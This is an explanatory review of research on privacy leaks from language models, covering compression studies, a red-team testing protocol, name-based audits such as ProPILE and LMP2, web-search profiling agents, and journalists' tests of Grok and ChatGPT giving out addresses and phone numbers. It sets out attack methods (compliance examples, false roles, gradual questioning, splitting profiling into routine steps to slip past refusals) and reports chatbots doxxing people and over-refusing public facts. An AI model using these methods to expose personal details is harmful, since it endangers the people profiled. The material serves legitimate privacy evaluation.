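Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, provide a rare comparison of the two kinds of leak in the same models. They studied how compression, which shrinks a model to save memory, affects its behaviour. To measure leaks from training, they gave each model the text before an email address in the Enron emails. To measure leaks of planted details, they put personal details such as phone numbers into a conversation and then asked for them in three settings. In the zero-shot setting, they asked without giving examples. In the protected setting, they first showed the model examples of an assistant refusing such requests, and in the attack setting they showed it examples of an assistant complying.

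The table gives results for the 13-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 and for the same model after mild compression with BASEL, FWSVD or SVD. The training-data score averages the recovery rates for the whole email address, the part before the @ sign and the domain.

| Model | Training-data leaks | Planted, zero-shot | Planted, protected | Planted, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.99% | 5.7% | 3.3% | 33.5% |
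| BASEL | 0.002% | 42.0% | 21.4% | 30.9% |
| FWSVD | 0.79% | 26.3% | 13.3% | 34.3% |
| SVD | 0.11% | 47.3% | 23.6% | 31.5% |

Compression greatly reduced leaks of training data but greatly increased leaks of planted details in the zero-shot and protected settings, so the results of one kind of test would be misleading about the other. A separate table in the paper gives the original model's training-data score as 1.91% rather than 3.99%, but the compressed models scored better than either figure.

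The researchers suggest that a compressed model can store less exact text, which reduces memorisation, and that compression also damages the model's ability to refuse. Weaker refusal doesn't explain all the results. In the zero-shot setting, the original model refused only 2.4% of requests, so losing those refusals can't account for an increase of 21 to 42 percentage points in leaks. The original model must usually have given a wrong or irrelevant answer. In the protected setting, the FWSVD and SVD versions refused about as often as the original, yet leaked at least four times as much. A model may therefore have a low leak rate because it fails to find the detail rather than because it protects it.

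In the attack setting, the original model leaked ten times as often after examples of compliance as after examples of refusal. The chat versions of Llama 2, which have post-training, leaked less than the base versions after examples of refusal, but they also leaked heavily after examples of compliance. Training a model to follow instructions helps it follow a privacy rule, but also makes it more likely to follow an attacker's instructions.

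The two scores can diverge because a planted detail is in the text given to the model, often with a policy that identifies it as private, whereas nothing marks a memorised phone number as private. The model passes the planted-detail test by following the policy. An attack such as the one on ChatGPT may not look like a request for personal data, so it may not trigger a refusal. A chatbot could therefore get a perfect score on *POLAR-Bench* and still have Ingrid's mobile number in its weights.

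A developer can partly close this gap by planting made-up details in the training data. *PANOPTICON* (Thornton, Pritom and Gupta, 2026) describes an earlier dataset, PANORAMA, that contains 9,674 fictional people and their online posts for this purpose. If a model trained on the posts gives out a phone number from them, the number must have come from training or from a guess, and it exposes no real person. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial chatbot because they don't control its training.

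Thornton and colleagues used the same fictional people to create 67,718 prompts of the kind that users might write, most of them containing personal details. Evaluators can use these prompts in planted-detail tests, but the dataset doesn't provide leak rates for chat products. The language model that wrote the prompts left personal details out of up to 6.6% of those that should have had them, depending on the topic, and put details into 8.5% of those that should have had none. Evaluators who don't check for these errors may credit a model with protecting a detail that wasn't in the prompt.

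### A protocol for a red-team test

Suppose outsiders want to test whether a stranger could get the private contact details of people like Ingrid from a commercial chatbot. They could follow these steps.

1. **Choose the targets and get their consent.** Volunteers should agree in advance to the kinds of detail the evaluator will seek, and should supply the correct answers for later checking. The evaluator should keep these answers out of the prompts and away from whoever writes the attacks. Fictional people with similar names and jobs can serve as controls, since any details the chatbot gives for them are invented or belong to someone else. A planted-detail test needs only fictional people. An untargeted attack, like the one on ChatGPT, can't have consent from everyone because nobody knows whose details will come out. The evaluator should therefore get ethical and legal advice before starting.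 *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) points out that the same leak can have different legal consequences for a security researcher, a malicious collector and an ordinary user, depending on factors such as their intent and legal basis for handling the data.

2. **Fix what the attacker knows.** For Ingrid, this might be her full name and the clinic where she works. Every prompt should stay within these limits, and nothing that the attacker typed should count as a disclosure. If the evaluator also wants to model a former partner who knows her old address, that is a separate test with its own results.

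3. **Choose the attacks.** A single-turn attack is cheap and easy to repeat. A multi-turn attack lets the attacker build a pretext or narrow down an answer, and the *POLAR-Bench* results suggest that leaving it out would hide many failures. A reasonable set includes a plain request as a baseline, false roles, yes/no questions and gradual questioning, in more than one language if the product supports them. The evaluator should develop the attacks on one group of people and measure them on another. Otherwise, the reported rate will partly reflect the choice of whichever attack happened to work on those people.

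4. **Set a budget.** With 40 volunteers, 40 fictional people, five attacks and ten attempts at each, the test needs 4,000 conversations. The budget should also limit the number of turns in each conversation and state when an attacker must stop. If attackers stop as soon as they succeed, the evaluator should record how many attempts each success took. Real and fictional targets should get the same number of attempts, or the comparison between them will be unfair.

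5. **Log the version and the settings.** Providers change their products without much notice, so the log should give the exact model name, the date and time, the type of account and whether search, memory and reasoning were on. Search and memory should be off in a test of memorisation, and each attempt should start a new conversation. The log should also contain the complete conversation, including any visible reasoning and any message from a filter. Repeating a small fixed set of prompts at the beginning and end can show whether the product changed during the test.

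6. **Verify every detail.** The evaluator should compare each one with the volunteers' records and class it as correct, outdated, misattributed, invented or unresolved. Someone who doesn't know which attack produced the answer should do this where possible. For details about people outside the test, the evaluator can search public records but shouldn't call the number to see who answers. Failure to find a detail is not proof that the chatbot invented it. In a planted-detail test, the evaluator should also confirm that each detail really was in the prompt.

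7. **Handle the findings safely.** Real details should go into encrypted storage that only a few people can open, with a date for deletion. Sending the answers to another company's judge model would disclose them again, so it is safer to run the judge locally or remove the details first. Volunteers should hear what the chatbot revealed about them. The developer should hear about any working attack before the public does, and both the ChatGPT researchers and Ahmed and colleagues allowed 90 days. The published report should give counts and types of attack, not the details or the prompts. Even a report without contact details can expose someone. As *Beyond Disclosure* notes, revealing that a person's record helped to train a hospital's model also reveals that the person was a patient.

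## Audits that ask models about named people

These audits give a model a person's name and measure which details it associates with that name, whereas red-team tests measure whether an attacker can get a personal detail out of a chatbot. The person named usually takes part, so the evaluator has their consent and can check the answers with them. Besides contact details, the audits cover many personal characteristics, such as eye colour and religion. Many of these are easy to guess, so the main difficulty is telling whether a correct answer reflects anything the model learned about that person.

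### ProPILE and WikiMem

The approach goes back to *ProPILE* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2023), a method that lets people check what a model might reveal about them. For example, someone concerned about their phone number can put their name, email address and postal address in a prompt and see whether the model supplies the number.

Kim and colleagues tested OPT-1.3B, a small open model, on details of thousands of people from its training data. They compared the probability the model assigned to each person's true detail with the probability it assigned to the same kind of detail from someone else. The true details were more probable on average, although the difference was not statistically significant for people's universities. The model rarely reproduced details exactly, and five hand-written templates recovered only 0.0047% of the phone numbers. The researchers raised this to 1.3% by optimising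 the prompt on 128 other people's records, which requires access to the model's weights.

Another person's detail is a badly matched control, because the prompt contains cues to Ingrid's own details. For example, a model could guess her email address from her name and her area code from her postal address.

ProPILE covers five kinds of detail. In 2025, Staufer extended the idea to 243 properties with WikiMem, a set of test statements based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each statement has gaps for a name and a value, as in "[name] works as [value]". Small changes in wording can change a model's response, so the test uses a basic version and ten paraphrases. The evaluator fills in the true value and 100 false alternatives from other people's records, then gives each value a score:

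score(*v*) = [NLL(generic, *v*) − NLL(name, *v*)] − average of [NLL(generic, *v*) − NLL(similar name, *v*)]

NLL, the negative log-likelihood, is higher when the model assigns a value a lower probability. The generic subject is a phrase such as "this person", so the left-hand bracket shows how much more probable the value becomes when the statement names Ingrid Vasko. The right-hand bracket does the same for names that look like hers, to correct for the effect of a name's appearance on the model's predictions. The generic term appears in both brackets and cancels out, so the score in effect compares how probable the value is with her name and with similar names.

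Staufer tested 15 open models on five properties, including occupation and place of birth. Llama 3.1 8B ranked the true value first in 38.8% of statements about 100 well-known people and 22.4% of statements about 100 lesser-known people. If one successful wording out of 11 is enough to count a fact as memorised, the rate for the well-known people rises above 80%. Even the lesser-known people had Wikidata entries, so these results are weak evidence about people who have none.

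### Adapting the test to closed models

WikiMem needs the model's probability for a statement that the evaluator wrote. Commercial chat models give probabilities only for their own output, if at all, and asking one to repeat the statement would mostly measure copying. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) solved this by having the model complete a word. Their tool, Language Model Privacy Probe (LMP2), covers 50 of WikiMem's properties, from hair colour and employer to medical condition and phone number.

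Suppose Ingrid lives in Bergen and wants to know whether a model links her with the city:

1. She enters her full name, chooses "residence" and types "Bergen".
2. LMP2 shortens her answer to its first two letters, "Be", and adds 20 random two-letter beginnings, such as "Lo" and "Us".
3. It puts each of the 21 beginnings at the end of five differently worded statements about where she lives. This makes 105 requests, each telling the model to return only the completed last word.
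4. It counts the answers and ranks them.

If an answer about Ingrid is started with "Lo", a model that has no information about her will probably complete it as "London". A model that strongly associates her with Bergen may answer "Bergen" despite that beginning. Getting the same answer after different beginnings is therefore a sign that the model associates that answer with her.

The ranking score for each answer is:

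score = 0.95 × *c* / *c*ₘₐₓ + 0.05 × *p*

Here *c* is the number of times the model gave the answer, and *c*ₘₐₓ is the count for the most frequent answer. The average probability of the answer, *p*, is what remains after subtracting its probability for a generic person. LMP2 also calculates a strength, *c* × *p*. In this invented result, 25 of the 105 requests gave no usable answer:

| Answer | Times given (*c*) | Average probability (*p*) | Strength | Ranking score |
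|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergen | 40 | 0.6 | 24 | 0.98 |
| Oslo | 20 | 0.4 | 8 | 0.50 |
| London | 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Berlin | 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.25 |

The tool also reports a confidence, which measures how much one answer dominates the others. It is the larger of the top answer's share of the total strength (here 24/36, or 67%) and the skewness of the strengths, so Ingrid would see a confidence of at least 67%. The confidence would be the same if the model had linked her just as consistently with Oslo, so it isn't the probability that the answer is right.

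LMP2 has two weaknesses that affect the results below. It leaves out WikiMem's comparison with similar names, so its results include whatever the model infers from the name. Five of the 105 requests also give the model the first two letters of the true answer.

### Famous people and people who don't exist

Staufer and Morehouse first tested eight models on 100 famous people and, as controls, 100 non-existent ones. They made the control names by recombining common first names and surnames, and removed any that matched a real person.

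They scored the answers about famous people with F1, which combines precision (the share of the tool's selected answers that are right) and recall (the share of the true answers that the tool found).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a singer has lived in four cities, and the tool selects two cities, one of them correct. Precision is 50%, recall is 25% and F1 is 0.33 out of a possible 1.

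Grok-3 had the highest average F1, at 0.54, followed by GPT-5 at 0.47. The lowest scores were 0.19 for Qwen3 4B and 0.16 for Ministral 8B, both small open models. The scoring was sometimes strict. For example, it marked "doctorate" as wrong for someone whose record said "Doctor of Philosophy".

Comparisons between models need care because probabilities were not available for GPT-5, Grok-3 and Cohere's Command A, so LMP2 counted each of their answers as one vote. If a model answers "Bergen" ten times with a probability of 90% and "Oslo" ten times with a probability of 20%, "Bergen" is 4.5 times as strong as "Oslo" when the probabilities are visible, but the two tie by votes. Voting also makes the correction for generic answers cruder, since a vote is discarded if the model gives the same answer about a generic person. Grok-3 and GPT-5 were scored the same way, so they can be compared with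 each other but not with Ministral 8B. The gap between large and small models is still probably real, since the five larger models, two of which have visible probabilities, averaged 0.48 and the three small ones averaged 0.22.

#### Confident defaults

Every model was less confident about the non-existent people than about the famous ones, which suggests that the models had learned something specific to the famous names. But models sometimes gave a stock answer with high confidence. For phone numbers, this was often "+1", the country code for the United States and Canada. For handedness, it was "ambidextrous", which describes very few people. The table shows how poorly GPT-4o's confidence predicted its precision for famous people.

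| Property | Confidence | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Native language | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Net worth | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Phone number | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| Eye colour | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Handedness | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| Medical condition | 0.39 | 0.29 |

Invented names help expose such defaults. If a model gives the same answer for Ingrid and for dozens of invented people, the answer is not evidence that the model holds information about her. Invented names are less suitable as controls for details that a name suggests. If one combines a Greek first name with a Finnish surname, a model may assign low confidence to any native language simply because the name points to two countries. Better controls for an audit of Ingrid would be invented names that sound like they come from the same country as hers.

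#### Phone numbers and dates of birth

Some of the precision figures are misleading. The paper's appendix gives precisions of 0.86 to 0.91 for phone numbers from Gemini 2.0 Flash, Command A and Grok-3. LMP2 often returns only the first part of a long value, and its matching rule can accept part of the true answer, so a country code may have counted as a match. The models are unlikely to have been able to give the full phone numbers of nine out of ten famous people.

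Dates of birth have a similar problem. Staufer and Morehouse point out that a random guess at a full date has less than a 1 in 35,000 chance of being correct, and take the high precision of GPT-4o and GPT-5 (at least 0.83) as evidence of memorisation. But the appendix lists a recall of zero for the same dates. By the paper's definitions, an answer that matches the true date should also count towards recall, so the two figures conflict. The models may well have memorised famous people's birthdays, but this test doesn't establish it.

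The results for mothers' names are more convincing. Precision was 0.71 for Grok-3 and 0.62 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.02 for Ministral 8B. Two letters narrow down a first name, but a model with no other information would rarely produce the right one.

### Guesses about ordinary people

Staufer and Morehouse then asked 303 residents of the European Union to use LMP2 on themselves. Each participant chose three of the 50 properties, entered the true values and judged GPT-4o's answers. The top answer was right 45% of the time overall, and at least 60% of the time for 11 of the 50 properties.

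Few people chose some of those 11. For example, the model gave three answers about awards received, two of them correct, and eight about the number of people the participant had killed, seven of them correct. It usually answered the latter question with zero.

The table shows selected results. The paper's text and its own table differ by up to about two percentage points, and the accuracy figures with a decimal place come from the text.

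| Property | People who chose it | Had seen or put it online | GPT-4o correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 87% | 94.4% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 44% | 82.9% |
| Native language | 56 | 66% | 77.8% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 33% | 74.3% |
| Number of children | 21 | 10% | 48% |
| Residence | 24 | 58% | 29% |
| Academic degree | 23 | 87% | 17% |
| Occupation | 30 | 83% | 7% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 49% | 4% |
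| Phone number | 4 | 50% | 0% |

#### Comparing with the commonest answer

A model can do well on some properties by base-rate guessing, which means giving the answer that is most common in the population. About 62% of the participants were men, so always answering "male" would have been right about that often. GPT-4o was right 94.4% of the time, but it also had everyone's first name, and a person with the same names could probably do about as well.

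GPT-4o's 82.9% accuracy on sexual orientation doesn't show that the model can detect anyone's orientation. Always answering "heterosexual" would be just as accurate if 83% of the participants were heterosexual, which is plausible for a general sample of adults. It would be more informative to know how often the model was right about gay and bisexual participants, and how often it wrongly described heterosexual participants as gay or bisexual.

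Staufer and Morehouse checked for this problem by looking at less common traits. If GPT-4o answered "brown" for everyone's eyes, it would be wrong about everyone with blue eyes. They found that accuracy remained fairly high for less common answers about gender, sexual orientation, eye colour and hair colour. This is good evidence that the model wasn't giving everyone the same answer, although they call the analysis exploratory because some answers applied to only one participant. They also acknowledge that it can't rule out guesses based on names. For example, a model that has learned which names are common in Sweden can guess blue eyes more often for people with those names.

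The two-letter cue is another possible explanation. LMP2's random beginnings always contain at least one vowel, but "blue", "brown", "green" and "grey" all begin with two consonants. A blue-eyed participant's requests therefore included "bl" but never "br" or "gr". The same applies to "blonde", "black" and "brown" hair. Subtracting the generic person's probability does little to correct this, because it changes only *p*, which has a 5% weight in the ranking. Five "bl" requests out of 105 wouldn't outweigh "brown" answers to nearly all the others, but they could decide the result if the other answers were scattered or unusable.

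A matched comparison could separate these explanations. The evaluator would repeat each participant's requests, including the two letters, with the names of other people of the same sex and nationality. If the model answered "blue" just as often for them, its answers would not be based on information about the participant's own eyes.

#### Signs of memorisation

GPT-4o was right about 60.8% of the details that participants had seen or put online, compared with 32.2% of the others. Staufer and Morehouse suggest that the model may therefore be doing more than inferring. But the comparison mixes different properties, and some that people most often put online, such as their sex, are also easy to guess. Occupations and academic degrees are a better test because they are often online but harder to guess, and GPT-4o was usually wrong about them.

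Two other results suggest guessing. Accuracy was 50.3% for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28.4% for those who thought it didn't. Accuracy was also slightly lower for people with rare names (45.6%) than for people with common names (50.0%), even though people with rare names should be easier to memorise because they have fewer namesakes.

The contrast with famous people is clearest for relatives' names. Participants asked for the name of a parent, sibling, spouse or child 40 times, and GPT-4o's top answer was right three times. For famous people, its precision on the same properties ranged from 0.32 for siblings to 0.75 for spouses. GPT-4o seems to have learned a good deal about famous people's families, but there is little sign that it memorised much about most participants.

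### What people chose to test

In a separate survey, 155 EU residents most feared that a model might know or invent their phone number, residence or medical conditions. But when the 303 participants used the tool, fewer than 3% chose phone number and fewer than 3% chose medical condition. Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, suggest that people may hesitate to enter sensitive details. People have some reason to hesitate, because although LMP2 keeps the full answer in the user's browser, the company that provides the model receives the person's name and the answer's first two characters.

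The 45% average accuracy is hard to interpret because people chose which properties to test. According to the paper's counts, sex, sexual orientation, native language, eye colour and hair colour made up 35% of the choices but 63% of the correct answers. Accuracy on the other properties was about 26%. A study that assigned properties at random would probably have reported a much lower average for the same model.

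It also leaves very little evidence about the most sensitive details. GPT-4o got none of the four phone numbers right, but four failures are consistent with a success rate of up to about 53%. The tool also tends to shorten long values, which makes it a poor test of phone numbers anyway.

People can also use these audits to look for someone else's personal details, such as a former partner's. LMP2 makes users agree not to do this, and Kim and colleagues suggest limiting such tools to people who have verified their identity.

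#### People who share a name

An audit that uses only a name assumes that the name identifies one person. Suppose another Ingrid Vasko is a well-known journalist in Oslo. When the veterinary nurse runs her audit, LMP2 might answer "Oslo" with high confidence. She would mark the answer as wrong, although the model may have correctly memorised where the journalist lives. She could also mark an answer about the journalist as correct because it happens to be true of both of them.

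Adding Ingrid's job to the prompt would help identify her, but Staufer and colleagues warn that context can also steer a model towards stereotypes. The word "nurse" alone makes "female" a more likely answer. Earlier results differ on whether context helps a model recall facts. In ProPILE, adding a person's phone number to their name made the model about five times as likely to reproduce their email address. In WikiMem, adding facts such as citizenship and occupation consistently lowered the scores. The results may differ because phone numbers and email addresses often appear side by side in training text, so one is a strong cue for the other.

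#### Privacy violations and control

Participants said 87% of the outputs were not privacy violations and 4% were, and they were unsure about the rest. Even when GPT-4o was right, they saw only 5% of its answers as violations. Yet 72% of participants said they would want language models to erase or correct personal data about them.

These answers are compatible because the questions covered different information. Participants judged violations involving details they had chosen and entered themselves, most of which were not very sensitive. The question about control covered any personal data a model might generate, including false claims. It also followed a short explanation of the EU's right to have personal data erased, which may have encouraged people to say yes. The 87% therefore doesn't measure how people would feel if a chatbot gave their home address to a stranger.

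### Use alongside adversarial tests

LMP2 measures what a model associates with a name rather than how well it resists an attacker. Its probes use no false roles, pretexts or persistent questioning, so they are not jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards. Asking a model to complete a word may still avoid refusals that a direct question would trigger. Staufer and Morehouse also used the models through an API, which has fewer safety filters than the consumer products. They note that their results may therefore be an upper limit, although a model might produce more if the prompt included more about the person. The results can't show how often a chatbot's users would see these details.

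The audits can also reveal false associations. A red-team test for leaks treats a wrong answer as a failed attack, so it would miss the problem if a model consistently linked Ingrid with a crime she didn't commit. An audit can reveal that link because it records the model's most consistent answer, whether or not it is true.

Audits can also help evaluators plan and interpret attacks. If a chatbot consistently gives the same answer about something hard to guess, such as a relative's name, that person is worth including in further tests. Base rates are just as useful in red-team tests, because a chatbot that seems to reveal someone's nationality may only have guessed it from the name.

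The results for ordinary people come only from GPT-4o, and the newest models in the wider test, GPT-5 and Grok-3, date from 2025, so neither set of results describes today's chatbots. LMP2's code is public, so others can repeat the audit on newer models. Staufer and colleagues recommend that audit tools record the prompts, model version and time of each test. A repeat should also include requests without the first two letters of the true answer, to show how much of the accuracy depends on those letters.

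## Tests of assistants that can search the web

An assistant with web search can give out a person's home address even if it has not memorised it. A test of such an assistant measures both whether it will look for the address and whether it can find it. A low leak rate could therefore mean that the assistant declines to look for addresses or that it is bad at searching.

Refusals can distort tests of search skill in the same way. *ToolSmith* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions about images by searching the web, found that GPT-5 refused to identify people even when the answer was a widely published fact about a public figure. The judge model marked these refusals as wrong answers, so on some benchmarks GPT-5 scored below a model with only eight billion parameters.

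### Separating willingness from search skill

If the evaluator makes one request per person for an address that the assistant should withhold, then:

leak rate = share of requests answered with an address × share of those addresses that are correct

Suppose two assistants each have a leak rate of 27%, meaning that they give out the correct home addresses of 27 volunteers out of 100. The first gives an address for 90 people and is right 30% of the time. The second gives an address for 30 people and is right 90% of the time. The first could leak three times as much if its developer improved the search tool. It also gives out 63 wrong addresses, some of which may be strangers' homes.

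To separate willingness from skill, an evaluator can make the same request with search off and with search on, and log every page that the assistant fetches. The model version, account, wording and number of attempts should stay the same. The log then helps to explain each answer:

| Search off | Search on | Is the address on a fetched page? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or wrong address | Correct address | Yes | The assistant retrieved it |
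| Correct address | Correct address | Yes | Memory, a guess or retrieval |
| Correct address | Correct address | No | Memory or a guess |
| Any answer | Wrong address | Yes | The page is outdated or about someone else |
| Any answer | Wrong address | No | The assistant invented or misremembered it |
| Any answer | Refusal | Yes | The assistant found the address but withheld it |

When an assistant refuses without searching, the test doesn't show how well it can search. The evaluator can measure that separately by asking for something harmless that is about as hard to find, such as the public phone number of Ingrid's clinic.

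Logging is harder with consumer products, because a chatbot may not cite every page it fetched. An API can give a complete log but may lack the filters that ordinary users encounter. If an evaluator tests the app with search on and the API with search off, any difference in results could therefore come from other differences between the two products as well as from search.

### Controlled comparisons

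#### Professors' contact details

Kim, Song and colleagues (2024) used an early version of this design in *When LLMs Go Online*. They asked models for the contact details of computer science professors at ten leading universities. They tested each model without tools, with a search tool that returned only short extracts from pages, and with tools for opening pages and following links.

With the full set of tools, GPT-4o found 95.9% of the email addresses, 91.2% of the office addresses and 71.4% of the phone numbers. The extracts alone worked less well for phone numbers and office addresses, partly because they often mixed details of several professors. Gemini 1.5 Flash refused with and without tools, so the test could not measure how well it finds these details.

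The researchers counted a test as successful if any of five answers matched information online, which raises the rates. Universities publish most of these details so that people can contact their staff. The results are good evidence that search helps a model find contact details, but they don't measure how often models leak private people's details.

#### Profiling for under $3

Chen and colleagues went beyond contact details. They divide exposed information into three tiers according to how much work a model has to do:

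- Direct identifiable information appears outright on a page, such as an email address.
- Contextually inferred information follows from clues in a single source, such as the city where a blogger lives.
- Aggregated mosaic information emerges only when the model combines several sources, none of which contains it. A person's weekly routine is an example.

The researchers first studied 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. Each model received a scientist's full name and main affiliation, and human annotators checked the facts it returned. The table shows selected results.

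| Model | Refusals, search off | Correct facts, search off | Refusals, search on | Correct facts, search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 0% | 0% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 96.7% | 0% | 0% | 8.2% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 70% | 0% | 0% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.8% |

With search on, all four models were equally willing to give personal details, but only GPT-4o was usually right. The models would therefore get the same rating from an evaluator who looked only at refusals. If the evaluator counted only correct facts, DeepSeek might get credit for protecting people when it had failed to find their details.

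Search may not have caused the fall in refusals, because Chen and colleagues ran the search-off tests through APIs and the search-on tests through the official web apps. The increase in GPT-4o's accuracy is harder to explain without search, since GPT-4o got nothing right with search off.

Chen and colleagues also built their own agent, IcebergExplorer, which searches in several rounds and checks new findings against what it already has. Running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it found an average of 96 facts per scientist, 93.05% of them correct, for less than $3 each. Three doctoral students who did the same task found an average of 15 facts in 18 minutes, all correct. The paper's abstract says the agent takes less than ten minutes, but the Gemini version took about 21. The GPT-4o version took about five minutes and was 92.44% accurate, but refused 30% of the time.

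The second study involved 30 volunteers from more varied backgrounds. IcebergExplorer, now running on GPT-4.1, found an average of 68 facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92.33% of the facts about themselves. For one volunteer, it combined harmless posts to work out a weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough income bracket. Volunteers can confirm private facts that an outside annotator can't, so this study provides stronger evidence than the first.

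These accuracy figures are the share of reported facts that were right, not how often the agent found a person's address. Many of the facts about the scientists were achievements, such as publications, or links to online profiles. The paper groups home addresses with other locations, so it doesn't show how often a stranger could get someone's home address.

#### Newer models with the same search tool

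*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison, using more recent models. Wen and Li generated 822 synthetic interviews from public information about real people who had identified themselves on a Reddit forum. They removed names and other direct identifiers, then asked models to name the person behind each interview. They tested four of the models both with and without search, giving each the same search tool and a limit of ten searches per interview.

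Search improved the results of all four models. Without it, three of them (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash) still identified 15% to 28% of the people. The five best configurations in the wider test, all of which had search, identified 47% to 48%. So an assistant with search may give a correct answer that it didn't find by searching. The researchers blocked search results from the Reddit forum, but its posts may have been in the models' training data, which would make these people easier to identify from memory than most people.

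Search also affected how far an attacker could rely on a model's stated confidence. When Kimi K3 lost access to search, its high-confidence answers covered 12.3% of the interviews instead of 39.4%, but were almost as precise as before. DeepSeek-V4 Flash became overconfident without search, and the precision of its "very high" confidence answers fell from 99% to 55%. A model with reliable stated confidence is more dangerous than its overall accuracy suggests, because an attacker can ignore its low-confidence answers.

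The test also shows why evaluators should log searches. In Wen and Li's tests of defences, adding privacy instructions reduced accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already retrieved it. At least one configuration never named anyone correctly, yet the right person still turned up in the search results for up to 62% of interviews. Anyone who could read the search log might see the name even when the final answer omitted it.

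Privacy instructions did almost nothing against IcebergExplorer. Chen and colleagues told four models to refuse tasks that would help to profile someone, but only GPT-4o blocked any requests, stopping 6.88% at one stage of the agent's work. This is probably because IcebergExplorer splits the work into routine steps, such as scoring a search result, while Wen and Li's models received an open request to identify someone.

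Neither study measures how often today's chatbots give out home addresses. Chen and colleagues used older models, and Wen and Li measured identification, which is a different task. Most of the evidence on address requests to ordinary chat products comes from journalists and campaigners.

### Field tests of chat products

#### Grok and home addresses

In December 2025, the technology site Futurism published a test of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Harrison Dupré, in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, reports that the free web version received short requests for the addresses of 33 people who were not public figures. It gave:

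- correct and current home addresses for ten people
- correct but outdated addresses for seven
- correct work addresses for four
- addresses or other details of the wrong people in a dozen cases
- one flat refusal.

These counts add up to 34, so either two categories overlap or "a dozen" is approximate. Grok often gave details that nobody had asked for, including phone numbers, email addresses and relatives' addresses.

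Futurism's test of Grok on 33 people gives different rates depending on what is counted. Grok gave current home addresses for 30% of them, which rises to 52% with outdated addresses included and 64% with workplaces as well. It refused only once, a compliance rate of about 97%. If the 33 people were a random sample, the 95% interval for the 30% figure would run from about 17% to 47%. The article doesn't explain how Futurism chose the names or confirmed the addresses, so the rate may not apply to people in general.

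ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all declined comparably simple requests. The article doesn't report how many names Futurism tried with each of them, so it supports a clear contrast with Grok but not a leak rate for the other three. It also doesn't give model versions or report a test with search turned off. Sherman (2026) points out in *Dear Chatbots* that the screenshots show at least some of the addresses attributed to a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal information.

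#### One question without a name

Sherman, a scholar at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, then quickly checked four other chatbots. He asked Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Meta AI whether they could provide someone's home address, and all four refused.

The question named nobody, so there was no address to find. It tested how the chatbots respond to the general idea, and a chatbot that refuses the general question could still answer a request about Ingrid. Sherman does not claim to have tested the chatbots thoroughly, and calls for research on more models and on attempts to bypass their safeguards.

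He then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else he might find someone's address. Gemini named specific people-search sites, while ChatGPT described such services in general terms and named ten only when he asked for a list. Neither answer contained a personal detail, so a standard leak test would score both as safe. An evaluator could record referrals as a separate outcome, because a refusal protects the person less if the chatbot then directs the user to a site that sells their address.

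#### Five chatbots and one journalist

In May 2026, Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review that chatbots were giving out people's real phone numbers. According to Gizmodo, her cases include a software developer in Israel who received customer-service calls after Gemini gave out his number. Her article also covered research by Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva into how people can use chatbots to find personal information, according to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab (2026) in *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People’s Real Phone Numbers*. The lab describes the research as ongoing and gives no success rates.

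Her article prompted a Gizmodo reporter to ask five chatbots for his own phone number:

| Chatbot | Phone number | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Gave a real number that he no longer has, then one belonging to a namesake | Gave an old home address |
| Grok | Refused, even when he claimed it was a matter of life and death | Recognised that he was asking about himself |
| Claude | Refused, even when he claimed to have been given the number before | None reported |
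| Perplexity | Refused | Gave his username on the messaging app Signal, and an email address with the text masked |
| Gemini | Refused | Gave two email addresses that he makes public, and named him as the owner of a number he gives out freely |

Secondary accounts disagree about whether Grok gave out a number, but the original article says that it refused.

The old number and address that ChatGPT gave apparently came from a PDF of a records request that the reporter had sent to a US government agency in 2016. ChatGPT plausibly found the PDF through search, but without a test with search turned off, he couldn't rule out memorisation. Perplexity may have copied its masked email address from a page rather than masking the address itself, because many websites replace email addresses with the same placeholder to stop automated programs from collecting them.

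Grok also somehow recognised the reporter, perhaps from his account. This weakens the test, because a chatbot may treat a request differently if it comes from the person concerned. A volunteer audit could have the same problem. Using a stranger's account would give a more realistic result.

#### What the field tests can support

The two journalists' tests got different results for Grok and ChatGPT. In December, Grok gave out addresses and ChatGPT declined. In May, ChatGPT gave out an old address and Grok refused to give a phone number. The developers may have changed their products in between, but the tests also differed in the people, the details requested and the wording. The reporter is a public figure whose old details were in an online document, while Futurism's 33 people were not public figures. Neither article describes the settings in enough detail for anyone to repeat the test and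 find out which difference mattered.

The main strength of these tests is their realism. The journalists used finished products in roughly the way a stalker might, and when a chatbot gives someone's correct current address, that person can verify the harm. One such answer proves that a product can fail, but showing how often it fails takes many more requests. Averaging the tests' results would be meaningless because Futurism counted people, Gizmodo described one person's conversations, and Sherman counted chatbots that refused a question that wasn't about a real person.

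### Whether repeating public records is a leak

Grok's defenders could argue that it revealed nothing new. Harrison Dupré acknowledges that the addresses may already have been in online databases, which generally don't violate US federal privacy law. Gizmodo points out that American cities once delivered phone books listing nearly everyone's number and address to every home, and people considered this normal. On this view, an assistant that repeats a public record is just a more convenient search engine, and whoever published the record is responsible. Refusing can also block people who have a good reason to look up an address, and *ToolSmith* shows that a cautious model can withhold even well-known facts about public figures.

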